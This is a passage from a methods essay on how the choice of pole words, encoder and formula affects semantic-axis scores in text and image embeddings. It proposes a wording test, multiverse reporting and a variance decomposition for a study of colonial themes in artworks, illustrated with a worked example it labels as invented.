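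The link between similarity and explained variation was less consistent. It appeared in the Wikipedia and New York Times collections, but was almost absent or slightly positive in both sets of Goodreads reviews. Coherence therefore seems to be the more reliable sign that two poles are too close together. Van der Togt and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the vocabulary sizes, although that has little bearing on the argument.

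### Training runs, formulas and words

*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) separated several sources of variation. It cites *Robustness and reliability of gender bias assessment in word embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) for the finding that using a different gender pair, or just a capital letter, can change the size and even the direction of a word's gender score.

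For each combination of three text collections and two embedding algorithms, Du and colleagues trained 32 models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They scored words with 23 gender pairs and three formulas. The first was the difference of two cosines, s. The second was a projection onto the axis, like p, but without normalising the word embeddings. The third was the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours that leaned masculine minus the share that leaned feminine.

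| What they varied | What they found |
|---|---|
| Random numbers in training | Most words and pairs had acceptable consistency, above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect |
| Words | Most sets of words had acceptable consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7 |
| Formula | Most words and pairs had low consistency |

The choice of formula was the largest source of disagreement. This matters less for a study that only ranks items, because words' scores under different formulas still correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. The consistency statistic falls when one formula spreads its scores more widely than another, but the correlation does not, which may partly explain why the two measures differ.

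The good result for words seems to conflict with *Bad Seeds*. But the 23 pairs all express one plain contrast, as in "father" and "mother" or "boy" and "girl", and Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items. If k standardised items have an average correlation of r with one another, then

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 is enough for an alpha of 0.7, while five items would need 0.32. So 23 pairs can form a reliable scale together even if any two of them agree poorly. This supports averaging many pairs, but it doesn't show that a study can rely on just one.

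Consistency also depended on the texts. Eight words about mathematics gave consistent gender scores in a Reddit forum about science, but in a forum about history their consistency was low and varied a lot with the algorithm and formula.

### The anchor reliability coefficient

Marshall Taylor, Dustin Stoltz and four co-authors propose a reliability measure for a single word list in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, published in *Sociological Methodology* in 2026. Their *anchor reliability coefficient* depends on whether an axis built from some of the pole terms can recognise the rest. The published code, *R/utils-embedding-relco.R*, calculates it for a two-pole axis as follows:

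1. Set aside half the terms from each pole, rounding down, and build the axis from the others.
2. Take an equal number of words that have nothing to do with the axis.
3. Make a series of short artificial documents. The first contains only the set-aside terms from one pole. Each later document swaps one of them for an unrelated word until only unrelated words remain, and then terms from the other pole replace those one by one.
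4. Measure how similar each document is to the axis.
5. Fit a straight line through these similarities and record its slope.
6. Repeat with new random splits of the terms, 100 times by default, and average the slopes.

Boisnard's colonial axis has five words at each pole, so two from each would go into the documents. One run might build the axis from "colonialism", "domination" and "exploitation" at one end and "formal", "timeless" and "universal" at the other, and then score these documents:

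| Document | Words | Position used for the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exoticism, otherness | 1.0 |
| 2 | otherness, bicycle | 0.8 |
| 3 | bicycle, envelope | 0.6 |
| 4 | envelope, aesthetic | 0.4 |
| 5 | aesthetic, decorative | 0.2 |

If the similarity to the colonial end fell by 0.05 from each document to the next, the slope would be 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. A clearly positive slope means the terms left out of the axis still lie towards their own ends, with unrelated words in between. A slope near zero means the terms don't share a direction.

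An axis can easily score above zero even when its words are not clear opposites. The example on the manual page for *test_anchors*, Cultural Cartography's code, uses an axis from "rest", "rested", "stay" and "stand" to "coming", "embarked", "fast" and "move". Few people would call "embarked" the opposite of "rested", yet the coefficient is 0.21 and the test against zero gives a t-value of 31. That test treats the 100 runs as separate observations, although they all reuse the same eight words. Increasing the number of runs to 10,000 would make the result look more certain without adding evidence.

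The size of the slope is more informative than its statistical significance. The paper gives some heuristic baselines for judging the size, and a researcher can also compare the slope with those of null axes in the same encoder.

The same software includes PairDir, Boutyline and Johnston's measure of how parallel the differences between paired words are. It averages 0.14 for the four pairs in the demonstration and 0.27 for all 16 possible pairings. The second figure is higher mainly because many of the 16 pairings share a word. Even eight unrelated words would average about 0.2 if paired in all 16 ways.

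The coefficient doesn't show why the terms belong together. If one pole's words are mostly unpleasant and the other's mostly pleasant, an axis could place "exploitation" at the correct pole based on its unpleasantness alone. The coefficient also only recombines words already on the list, so it can't show whether another suitable list would rank the corpus differently.

In *Bias Silhouette Analysis*, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth apply a bias measure with many subsets of a word list to two embeddings, one known to be biased and one known to be unbiased. Less variation between subsets indicates a more robust list, and the gap between the two embeddings indicates whether the measure is accurate. An equivalent test of a political axis would need an encoder known to have no political associations with art, which is hard to imagine.

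### More words, and words in another language

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, built semantic axes to control a robot's face while a language model writes its reply. They used three axes: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). For each axis, they took the most extreme words from a lexicon with human ratings as the pole terms.

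Using six language models, one earlier study varied the number of terms per pole from 10 to 80 and compared the resulting axes with ratings of 300 other words. Results were unstable with few terms, improved as the lists grew and levelled off at about 50. With 50 terms, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 for valence, 0.65 to 0.83 for arousal and 0.57 to 0.71 for dominance. Each axis was tested on words for which its quality was most salient, which probably made the correlations higher than they would be for ordinary words.

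Fifty words won't suit every study. Liu and colleagues had thousands of rated words to choose from, and nearly every adjective has some valence. Someone looking for fifty words for "colonialism" would soon be adding words for trade, war or travel, and the list would then measure something broader. Choosing words with extreme ratings doesn't always work well either. The poles that An and colleagues took from the ends of a sentiment lexicon did worse than ten hand-picked words.

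For one small model, Liu and colleagues also rebuilt the axes from Chinese words:

| Axis | Correlation with ratings, English pole terms | Correlation with ratings, Chinese pole terms |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.837 | 0.823 |
| Arousal | 0.665 | 0.803 |
| Dominance | 0.663 | 0.702 |

This is impressive, because every pole term changed and none of the three axes got much worse. The English and Chinese axes could still disagree on individual words, since two sets of scores can each correlate at 0.8 with the same ratings and at only 0.28 with each other. Liu and colleagues don't report a direct comparison. They found that axes built from English words gave similar positions to synonyms in five languages, with an average cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.41 for random axes.

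### What carries over to images

All of these experiments scored words or texts. In CLIP and SigLIP the pole terms also pass through a text encoder, so the choice of list should matter there too, but the size of the effect may be quite different. CLIP matched one photograph to either "dog" or "frog" depending on the phrasing, which shows that even a trivial rewording can move an image across zero. Bux and colleagues found that using phrases or single poles changed how well encoders agreed, though they compared forms of wording rather than alternative words for one idea.

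Most of the disagreement between formulas should disappear, because s and p rank normalised image embeddings identically. The neighbour count could still rank them differently.

Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. A researcher who downloads CLIP gets the result of a single run, so the scores repeat exactly, but another run on the same data might have given different scores. Du and colleagues make this point about ready-made word embeddings, which keep the random effects of the run that produced them. Comparing OpenAI CLIP with SigLIP can't isolate these effects, because the two models also differ in training data and loss.

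The dependence on texts matters most for the artwork study. If the same female words can be consistent with each other in romance reviews but not in history reviews, Boisnard's five colonial words may also form a consistent pole in one encoder and a loose collection in another. That could partly explain why 81.8% of works fall on the colonial side in OpenCLIP but 9.2% do in SigLIP. Calculating the anchor reliability coefficient in each text encoder would be an easy check, and a low value in SigLIP would be a reason to set its 9.2% aside. A high value would be less conclusive, because an axis can separate the words well even if the paintings hardly vary along it.

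### Reliable lists that measure the wrong thing

A highly reliable axis can still be invalid. One published list that Antoniak and Mimno examined was meant to represent ugliness, and it included "fat", "chubby", "obese", "fatty" and "overweight". An axis built from these words would measure body weight rather than ugliness, but it would do so reliably. The words are so close in meaning that an axis built from some of them would easily place the others at the same end, and replacing "chubby" with "plump" would change almost nothing.

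Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Crowdworkers had checked the words on that list, and they evidently shared the stereotype. Similarly, a critic who replaced Boisnard's colonial terms with "imperialism", "subjugation" and "plunder" might get nearly the same ranking of the artworks. That would show that the ranking doesn't depend on particular words, but not that colonialism is the opposite of formal beauty, because both lists are based on that assumption. A Chinese translation of the list would be based on it too.

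Choosing words to raise reliability can even make an axis less valid. The code for the anchor reliability coefficient reports how much each term contributes, which makes it easy to drop the terms that contribute least. On the colonial axis, a researcher might drop "exoticism" and "otherness" and keep "domination" and "exploitation". The coefficient would probably rise, but the axis would lose the part of colonialism that a painting is most likely to show. Du and colleagues did not study validity and call for separate work on it.

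## Running a wording test and reading its outcome

In a wording test, the researcher scores the same images with several versions of the pole terms and compares the results. Much of the work is deciding, before any scoring, which versions should agree. The colonial axis is a good candidate for this test because the share of works on its colonial side ranged from 9.2% in SigLIP to 81.8% in OpenCLIP.

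### Fixing the claim

Those percentages could support the claim that SigLIP puts fewer works on the colonial side than the other encoders do. They hardly test Boisnard's suggestion that SigLIP's sense of "exoticism" resists political readings of non-Western art, because they cover the whole corpus and most of the works are Western. A better test would be whether SigLIP ranks the fifteen African masks lower on the axis, relative to the other works, than OpenAI CLIP does.

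The researcher should write down the claim and the result that would count against it. For the masks, the researcher could write, "With every equivalent wording, the masks' average rank is less colonial in SigLIP than in OpenAI CLIP. One reversal counts against this claim." Hung (2026) did something similar in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* before measuring the preferences that AI models express. Hung recorded four predictions, each with the observation that would count against it, and a rule to report any result within the range expected without an effect as a null result.

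Anyone who has read the artwork study already knows what the original list gives, so the test is only blind for the new wordings.

### Three kinds of alternative wording

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, sort alternative analyses into equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain, based on whether there is reason to expect the same answer from them. Only equivalent analyses belong in a single pool, and the researcher has to justify the sorting.

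The same sorting works for pole terms. Apart from the original list, these are illustrations that specialists would need to check before a real study:

| Kind | Aesthetic pole | Colonial pole |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | aesthetic, decorative, formal, timeless, universal | colonialism, domination, exoticism, exploitation, otherness |
| Near-synonyms | artistic, ornamental, stylistic, eternal, common to all people | colonial rule, subjugation, exoticization, plunder, foreignness |
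| Museum-label register | craftsmanship, ornament, composition, classic, admired everywhere | colonial period, foreign rule, exotic subject, forced labour, distant peoples |
| German | ästhetisch, dekorativ, formal, zeitlos, universell | Kolonialismus, Herrschaft, Exotik, Ausbeutung, Fremdheit |
| Rival conception | local, inherited, traditional, isolated, self-contained | colonial encounter, trade, exchange, borrowing, mixture |

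Near-synonyms should be equivalent. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, Kishore (2026) recommends writing six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before data collection. Paraphrases that change the concept exaggerate the error, and nearly identical ones hide it.

It is often unclear whether a word list in a different register or language is equivalent to the original. "Forced labour" describes something a picture can show, whereas "exploitation" can also be a critic's judgement of the picture. A German list may fail only because the encoder has seen little German. A French list would be a weaker test than it looks, because "domination" and "exploitation" are spelled the same in French and English. If specialists can't agree that such a list is equivalent, its results should be reported separately.

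Rival conceptions are deliberately not equivalent. The rival conception in the table might come from a historian who sees colonial art mainly as a meeting of traditions. Someone who holds the rival view should write the word list, because a researcher who chooses the words for an opponent is likely to represent that view poorly.

Del Giudice and Gangestad show that pooling alternatives that are not equally justified can hide a real effect. They simulated data in which inflammation had an effect of 0.20 on depression, then ran 1,216 versions of the analysis. The median estimate was 0.01, which a reader would have taken to mean no effect. Sorting the choices by whether they were justified left two sets of six versions. Pooling colonial word lists that use "exploitation" with lists that use "exchange" could hide a real pattern in the same way.

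### Changing the lists piece by piece

Replacing the whole word lists shows whether a result depends on wording, and smaller changes help locate the cause. When a pole is an average of word embeddings, dropping one word at a time takes little computation because the researcher can reuse the embeddings of the remaining words. If the masks' colonial score falls by more than half when "exoticism" is removed, the finding is mainly about exoticism.

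Resampling shows how much the result depends on which words were chosen for the list. The researcher collects perhaps twelve acceptable words for each pole, draws five from each set at random, scores the corpus, and repeats this 1,000 times. The spread of the results reflects only the words in the pool, so resampling can't replace lists written by other people.

A wording test needs to vary the words at both poles. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions inside language models from prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Pairing six wordings of the first kind with six of the second gave 36 directions. Changing only the wording of the ordinary prompts moved the correlation between a model's score and its size from +0.94 to −0.82. These were language models rather than image-text encoders, and each correlation came from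 only four models, but the slopes were reproducible on separate halves of the test items. On the colonial axis, a researcher who rewrites only the colonial words would miss whatever "timeless" and "universal" contribute. Writing three word lists for each pole and pairing each list with every list for the opposite pole gives nine axes.

A wording test can also vary templates and punctuation. The template "a work of art about colonialism" suits both paintings and masks, while "a painting of colonialism" would be wrong for the masks. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 search queries on about a million video stills with seven CLIP-type models and found that even a full stop at the end of a query could change the results. With synonyms and paraphrases, the old and new top results overlapped very little.

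That result is a warning about near-synonyms, but the test was harsh. Picking the best ten stills out of a million depends on tiny differences in score, and a query has no opposite pole to cancel what all texts share. The order of 300 artworks along an axis may change less with the wording. But published lists of the ten highest-scoring works, like those in the artwork study, can have the same problem, so a wording test should include how much the top tens from different wordings overlap.

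The researcher can check new lists before scoring any art. Stoltz and colleagues test a direction on words that people had rated as strongly related to the concept and that weren't used to build the direction. For the colonial axis, a historian could set aside twenty words for each pole. If the axis built from a list places many of these words on the wrong side in the text encoder, the list is faulty, and discarding it at this stage can't favour a particular result for the masks.

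Finally, the test needs null axes in the same encoders, meaning axes between opposing words unrelated to colonialism, such as "punctual" and "tardy". These are needed because two colonial word lists might rank the artworks alike only because almost any axis separates photographs from paintings.

### Reporting every version

Other fields report this many results with a *multiverse analysis*, which runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports them all. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) gives a procedure for one form of it. The analyst lists the versions that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another, then plots their results in order of size. Marks beneath each result show which choices produced it. The analyst then tests the results jointly.

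Their main example is a study that found hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified 1,728 reasonable versions of its analysis. Most pointed in the same direction as the original result, but only 37 supported it convincingly. Critics had argued over which single version was right, and the plot made much of that argument unnecessary. They also suggest that researchers register the whole set of versions in advance, instead of committing blindly to one.

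For the masks, each point on the plot could show the difference in their average rank between SigLIP and OpenAI CLIP, with marks below it to identify the word list, template and averaging method. Readers would then see immediately if every point below zero came from a list containing "exoticism".

A joint test is harder to interpret here. The researcher could shuffle which fifteen works count as masks and recompute every version to test whether the masks differ from fifteen random works. They probably do, because they are photographs of objects among paintings. A significant result would therefore show that the colonial words were responsible only if the difference were also larger than on the null axes.

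Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn against treating the most frequent result as the most probable. If nine of ten lists agree, that doesn't mean they have a 90 percent chance of being right, because the lists may share words and the same researcher may have written them all. They also point out that a multiverse can't support a conclusion when its versions answer different questions. It can still show how ambiguous the original question was.

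### What to calculate

Four quantities are enough for most studies. The decomposition needs the scores from all the encoders together, while the researcher calculates the other three for each encoder separately:

- The rank correlation between the images' scores under two wordings shows whether the order holds.
- The share of images that change side shows how many individual classifications depend on the wording.
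- The range of the percentage across wordings shows how far a headline figure could move.
- A decomposition shows how much of the variation comes from the encoder, the wording and the combination of the two.

The share of works that change sides is at least as large as the change in the percentage, and it can be much larger because works that cross in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

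The decomposition comes from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that treats each choice in a measurement as a possible source of variation. Kishore uses simulated ratings to show why it is needed. When one model rated the same texts five times with one prompt, the ratings agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as acceptable too. An image encoder gives identical scores every time, so repeated runs would agree perfectly but, as in the simulation, would not show how much the wording affects the scores.

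For the order of the images, a few averages are enough. Convert each set of scores to ranks and find the average correlation between sets that share an encoder but not a wording (E), a wording but not an encoder (W), or neither (N). With every image scored in every combination, the variation divides into these shares:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Order common to all encoders and wordings | N |
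| Order specific to an encoder, whatever the wording | E − N |
| Order specific to a wording, whatever the encoder | W − N |
| Order specific to one combination of encoder and wording | 1 − E − W + N |

The last share also contains any other noise, because there is only one observation for each combination of conditions. Scoring a second photograph of every artwork would separate this noise from the rest of the share. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has the same limitation.

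### An invented example

Suppose a researcher scores 300 artworks in three encoders with five wordings of the colonial axis. Specialists have accepted the first four as equivalent, and a critic of the study wrote the fifth. All the numbers here are invented. These are the percentages of works on the colonial side:

| Wording | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 72 | 81 | 12 |
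| Near-synonyms, first list | 45 | 78 | 15 |
| Near-synonyms, second list | 66 | 87 | 9 |
| Museum-label register | 53 | 82 | 12 |
| Rival conception | 34 | 42 | 62 |

And these are the other results:

| Measure | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the percentage, equivalent wordings | 27 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| Works that change side, original to first near-synonyms | 29% | 12% | 21% |
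| Rank correlation between equivalent wordings | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Rank correlation of equivalent wordings with the rival | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Rank correlation with null axes, ignoring the sign | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Each percentage can be split into parts due to the encoder, the wording and their combination. The twelve equivalent results average 51 percent. Encoder A averages 8 points above that and the original list 4 points above it, so adding the two effects predicts 63 percent for encoder A with the original list. The actual result is 72 percent, and the remaining 9 points are due to the combination. When these parts are squared and summed over all twelve results, the encoder accounts for 95 percent of the variation, the wording for 2 percent and the combination for 3 percent.

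Adding the fifth wording, which expresses the rival conception, lowers the encoder's share to 62 percent and raises the combination's to 36 percent, because encoder C goes from the lowest percentage to the highest. A researcher who pooled all five wordings would conclude that the differences between encoders depend heavily on phrasing, although they barely change across the four wordings that express the same idea.

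For the order of the works under the four equivalent wordings, E is 0.66, the average of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.21. If W is 0.24 and N is 0.20, the order shared across all encoders and wordings accounts for 20 percent of the variation, the encoders' own orders for 46 percent, the wordings for 4 percent, and the combinations of encoder and wording for 30 percent.

### Reading the outcome

In encoder A, the order of the works holds, but the percentage on the colonial side falls from 72 to 45. Between those two wordings, 84 works leave the colonial side and only 3 join it. The movement is nearly all in one direction because each wording adds its own constant to every score, which shifts the zero point. The researcher can report which works are more colonial than others according to encoder A, but should drop the percentage or measure it against a reference set.

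Encoder C's axis is the least trustworthy, even though its percentage is the steadiest. Its share of colonial works rises from 12% to 15%, but 27 works leave the colonial side and 36 others join it. Its axes built from near-synonyms agree at 0.21, about as much as the colonial axis agrees with axes about punctuality. When near-synonyms disagree this much, the instrument is unreliable. A large constant could keep most works on the aesthetic side under every wording, even if the few exceptions were almost arbitrary. This could be true of SigLIP's 9.2%, and the published percentages aren't enough to rule it out.

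More word lists would make encoder C's average steadier. With an average correlation of 0.21 between lists, about fifteen lists would give a reliability of 0.8. But if the lists agree no more than null axes do, that average would reliably measure whatever separates these artworks on any axis.

With encoders A and B, equivalent lists rank the works in much the same order but the rival list ranks them differently, which is the pattern of a contested concept. Neither order is wrong, so the researcher should give each axis its own name, such as "colonial subjection" and "colonial exchange", and shouldn't average them or call either one "the colonial axis". If the rival list had given the same order, the result would be stronger than agreement among synonyms, provided the agreement was well above that of the null axes.

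A and B also differ in ways that persist across wordings, which is evidence about those two encoders only. In Kishore's simulation, the estimate of how much models differ in average severity was 0.077, but with only three models its confidence interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. Three encoders are too few to show how much encoders differ in general, though a study can still describe how those three treat the corpus.

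Real measurements can be much worse than this example. Noël found that only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from the model itself, and that most of the rest came from how each model responded to each prompt. Adding test items could never raise reliability above 0.021, but adding prompts could raise it to 0.541. If the artwork scores behave similarly, the larger corpus that Boisnard recommends would improve the comparison between encoders only a little, while more wordings would improve it a lot.

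Hung tested 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, with five ways of asking AI models for their preferences. The results showed that 87.6 percent of the variation between models depended on the way of asking. This figure stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 percent when Hung left out each model or way of asking in turn, so no single one was responsible for it. In the invented example the figure is 39 percent, since the combinations account for 30 of the 76 points that are specific to an encoder. Hung also ran the calculation on artificial data with no such dependence, and it still gave values up to 36.5 percent in 95 percent of cases. A wording test needs a similar baseline, because this method can produce an apparent dependence from noise.

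The choice of artworks also adds uncertainty. Bux and colleagues resampled their objects 1,000 times to get an interval for the agreement between encoders on each axis. They would offer a word pair as a design control if the whole interval lay above the level of the irrelevant pairs, mark it as provisional if the interval included that level, and withhold it if the estimate was no higher than that level. The same rule would work for agreement between wordings. Encoder C's colonial axis would then be provisional at best, because its agreement of 0.21 is so close to the 0.20 of its null axes that the interval would almost certainly include that level.

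### Would instability confirm Boisnard's thesis?

Boisnard expects other pole terms to give different results, "thereby further confirming our thesis" that closeness in an embedding space doesn't match closeness in meaning in any stable way. Different results would support this thesis only if they came from near-synonyms. If terms for the rival conception rank the works differently, that isn't evidence of instability, because a good measure should give different results for different concepts. Even disagreement between near-synonyms would be modest support, since an encoder whose output changes when a full stop is added would produce the same disagreement without any political or cultural cause.

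The same disagreement would count against Boisnard's labels for the encoders, such as "institutional" for OpenAI CLIP and "semiotic" for SigLIP. The labels only make sense if each encoder has its own regime, a lasting way of sorting art. If SigLIP sorts the works one way for "domination" and another for "subjugation", it has no such regime, at least on this axis.

The study conflates two kinds of instability. Its evidence is that different encoders give different results for the same words, while its stated limitation is that the same encoder may give different results for different words. Differences between encoders point to distinct regimes only if they are much larger than differences between equivalent wordings. With only one wording for each axis, the study can't make this comparison, because a single set of scores doesn't separate an encoder's lasting order from its reaction to a particular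 word list.

No outcome of a wording test could count against the study if stable results confirm that encoders have regimes and unstable results confirm that geometry and meaning don't match. The study can avoid this problem by stating in advance which conclusion each outcome would weaken. Instability across near-synonyms should count as evidence that geometry and meaning don't match and as evidence against regimes, and stability should count the other way.

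One reply is that an encoder's regime might be the way it responds to different words. SigLIP might respond strongly to "exoticism" and hardly at all to "exploitation", in which case its results would follow a consistent pattern even as they changed. A researcher could test this by putting each word into several new lists and scoring a second collection of art. If the responses were the same, that would be a real finding about SigLIP, but it would cover only two words and fall far short of showing that SigLIP projects the vocabulary of contemporary theory onto art.

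### What to publish

A reader should be able to repeat the test and add to it. That requires:

- the claim, the result that would have counted against it, and the date when the researcher fixed both;
- every list of pole terms, including discarded ones, with its author and the reason for treating it as equivalent, uncertain or rival;
- the exact text that went into the encoder, with capitals, punctuation and template, and whether the researcher averaged the words or encoded them together;
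- the exact version of each encoder and how the images were cropped;
- both cosines for every image, encoder and wording;
- the rank correlations, changes of side, ranges and decomposition, with the null axes beside them.

Technical details that a method's description leaves open can affect the scores. Noël reconstructed a published method in 12 ways that all fitted its description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5 percent of the variation in the scores, more than any other source.

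The image embeddings are worth publishing too. For 303 artworks in OpenAI's large CLIP model, they are about 233,000 numbers, which fit in a small file that contains none of the pictures. With that file, a historian who thinks the pole terms are wrong could write new ones, encode them and score the whole corpus in a few minutes.
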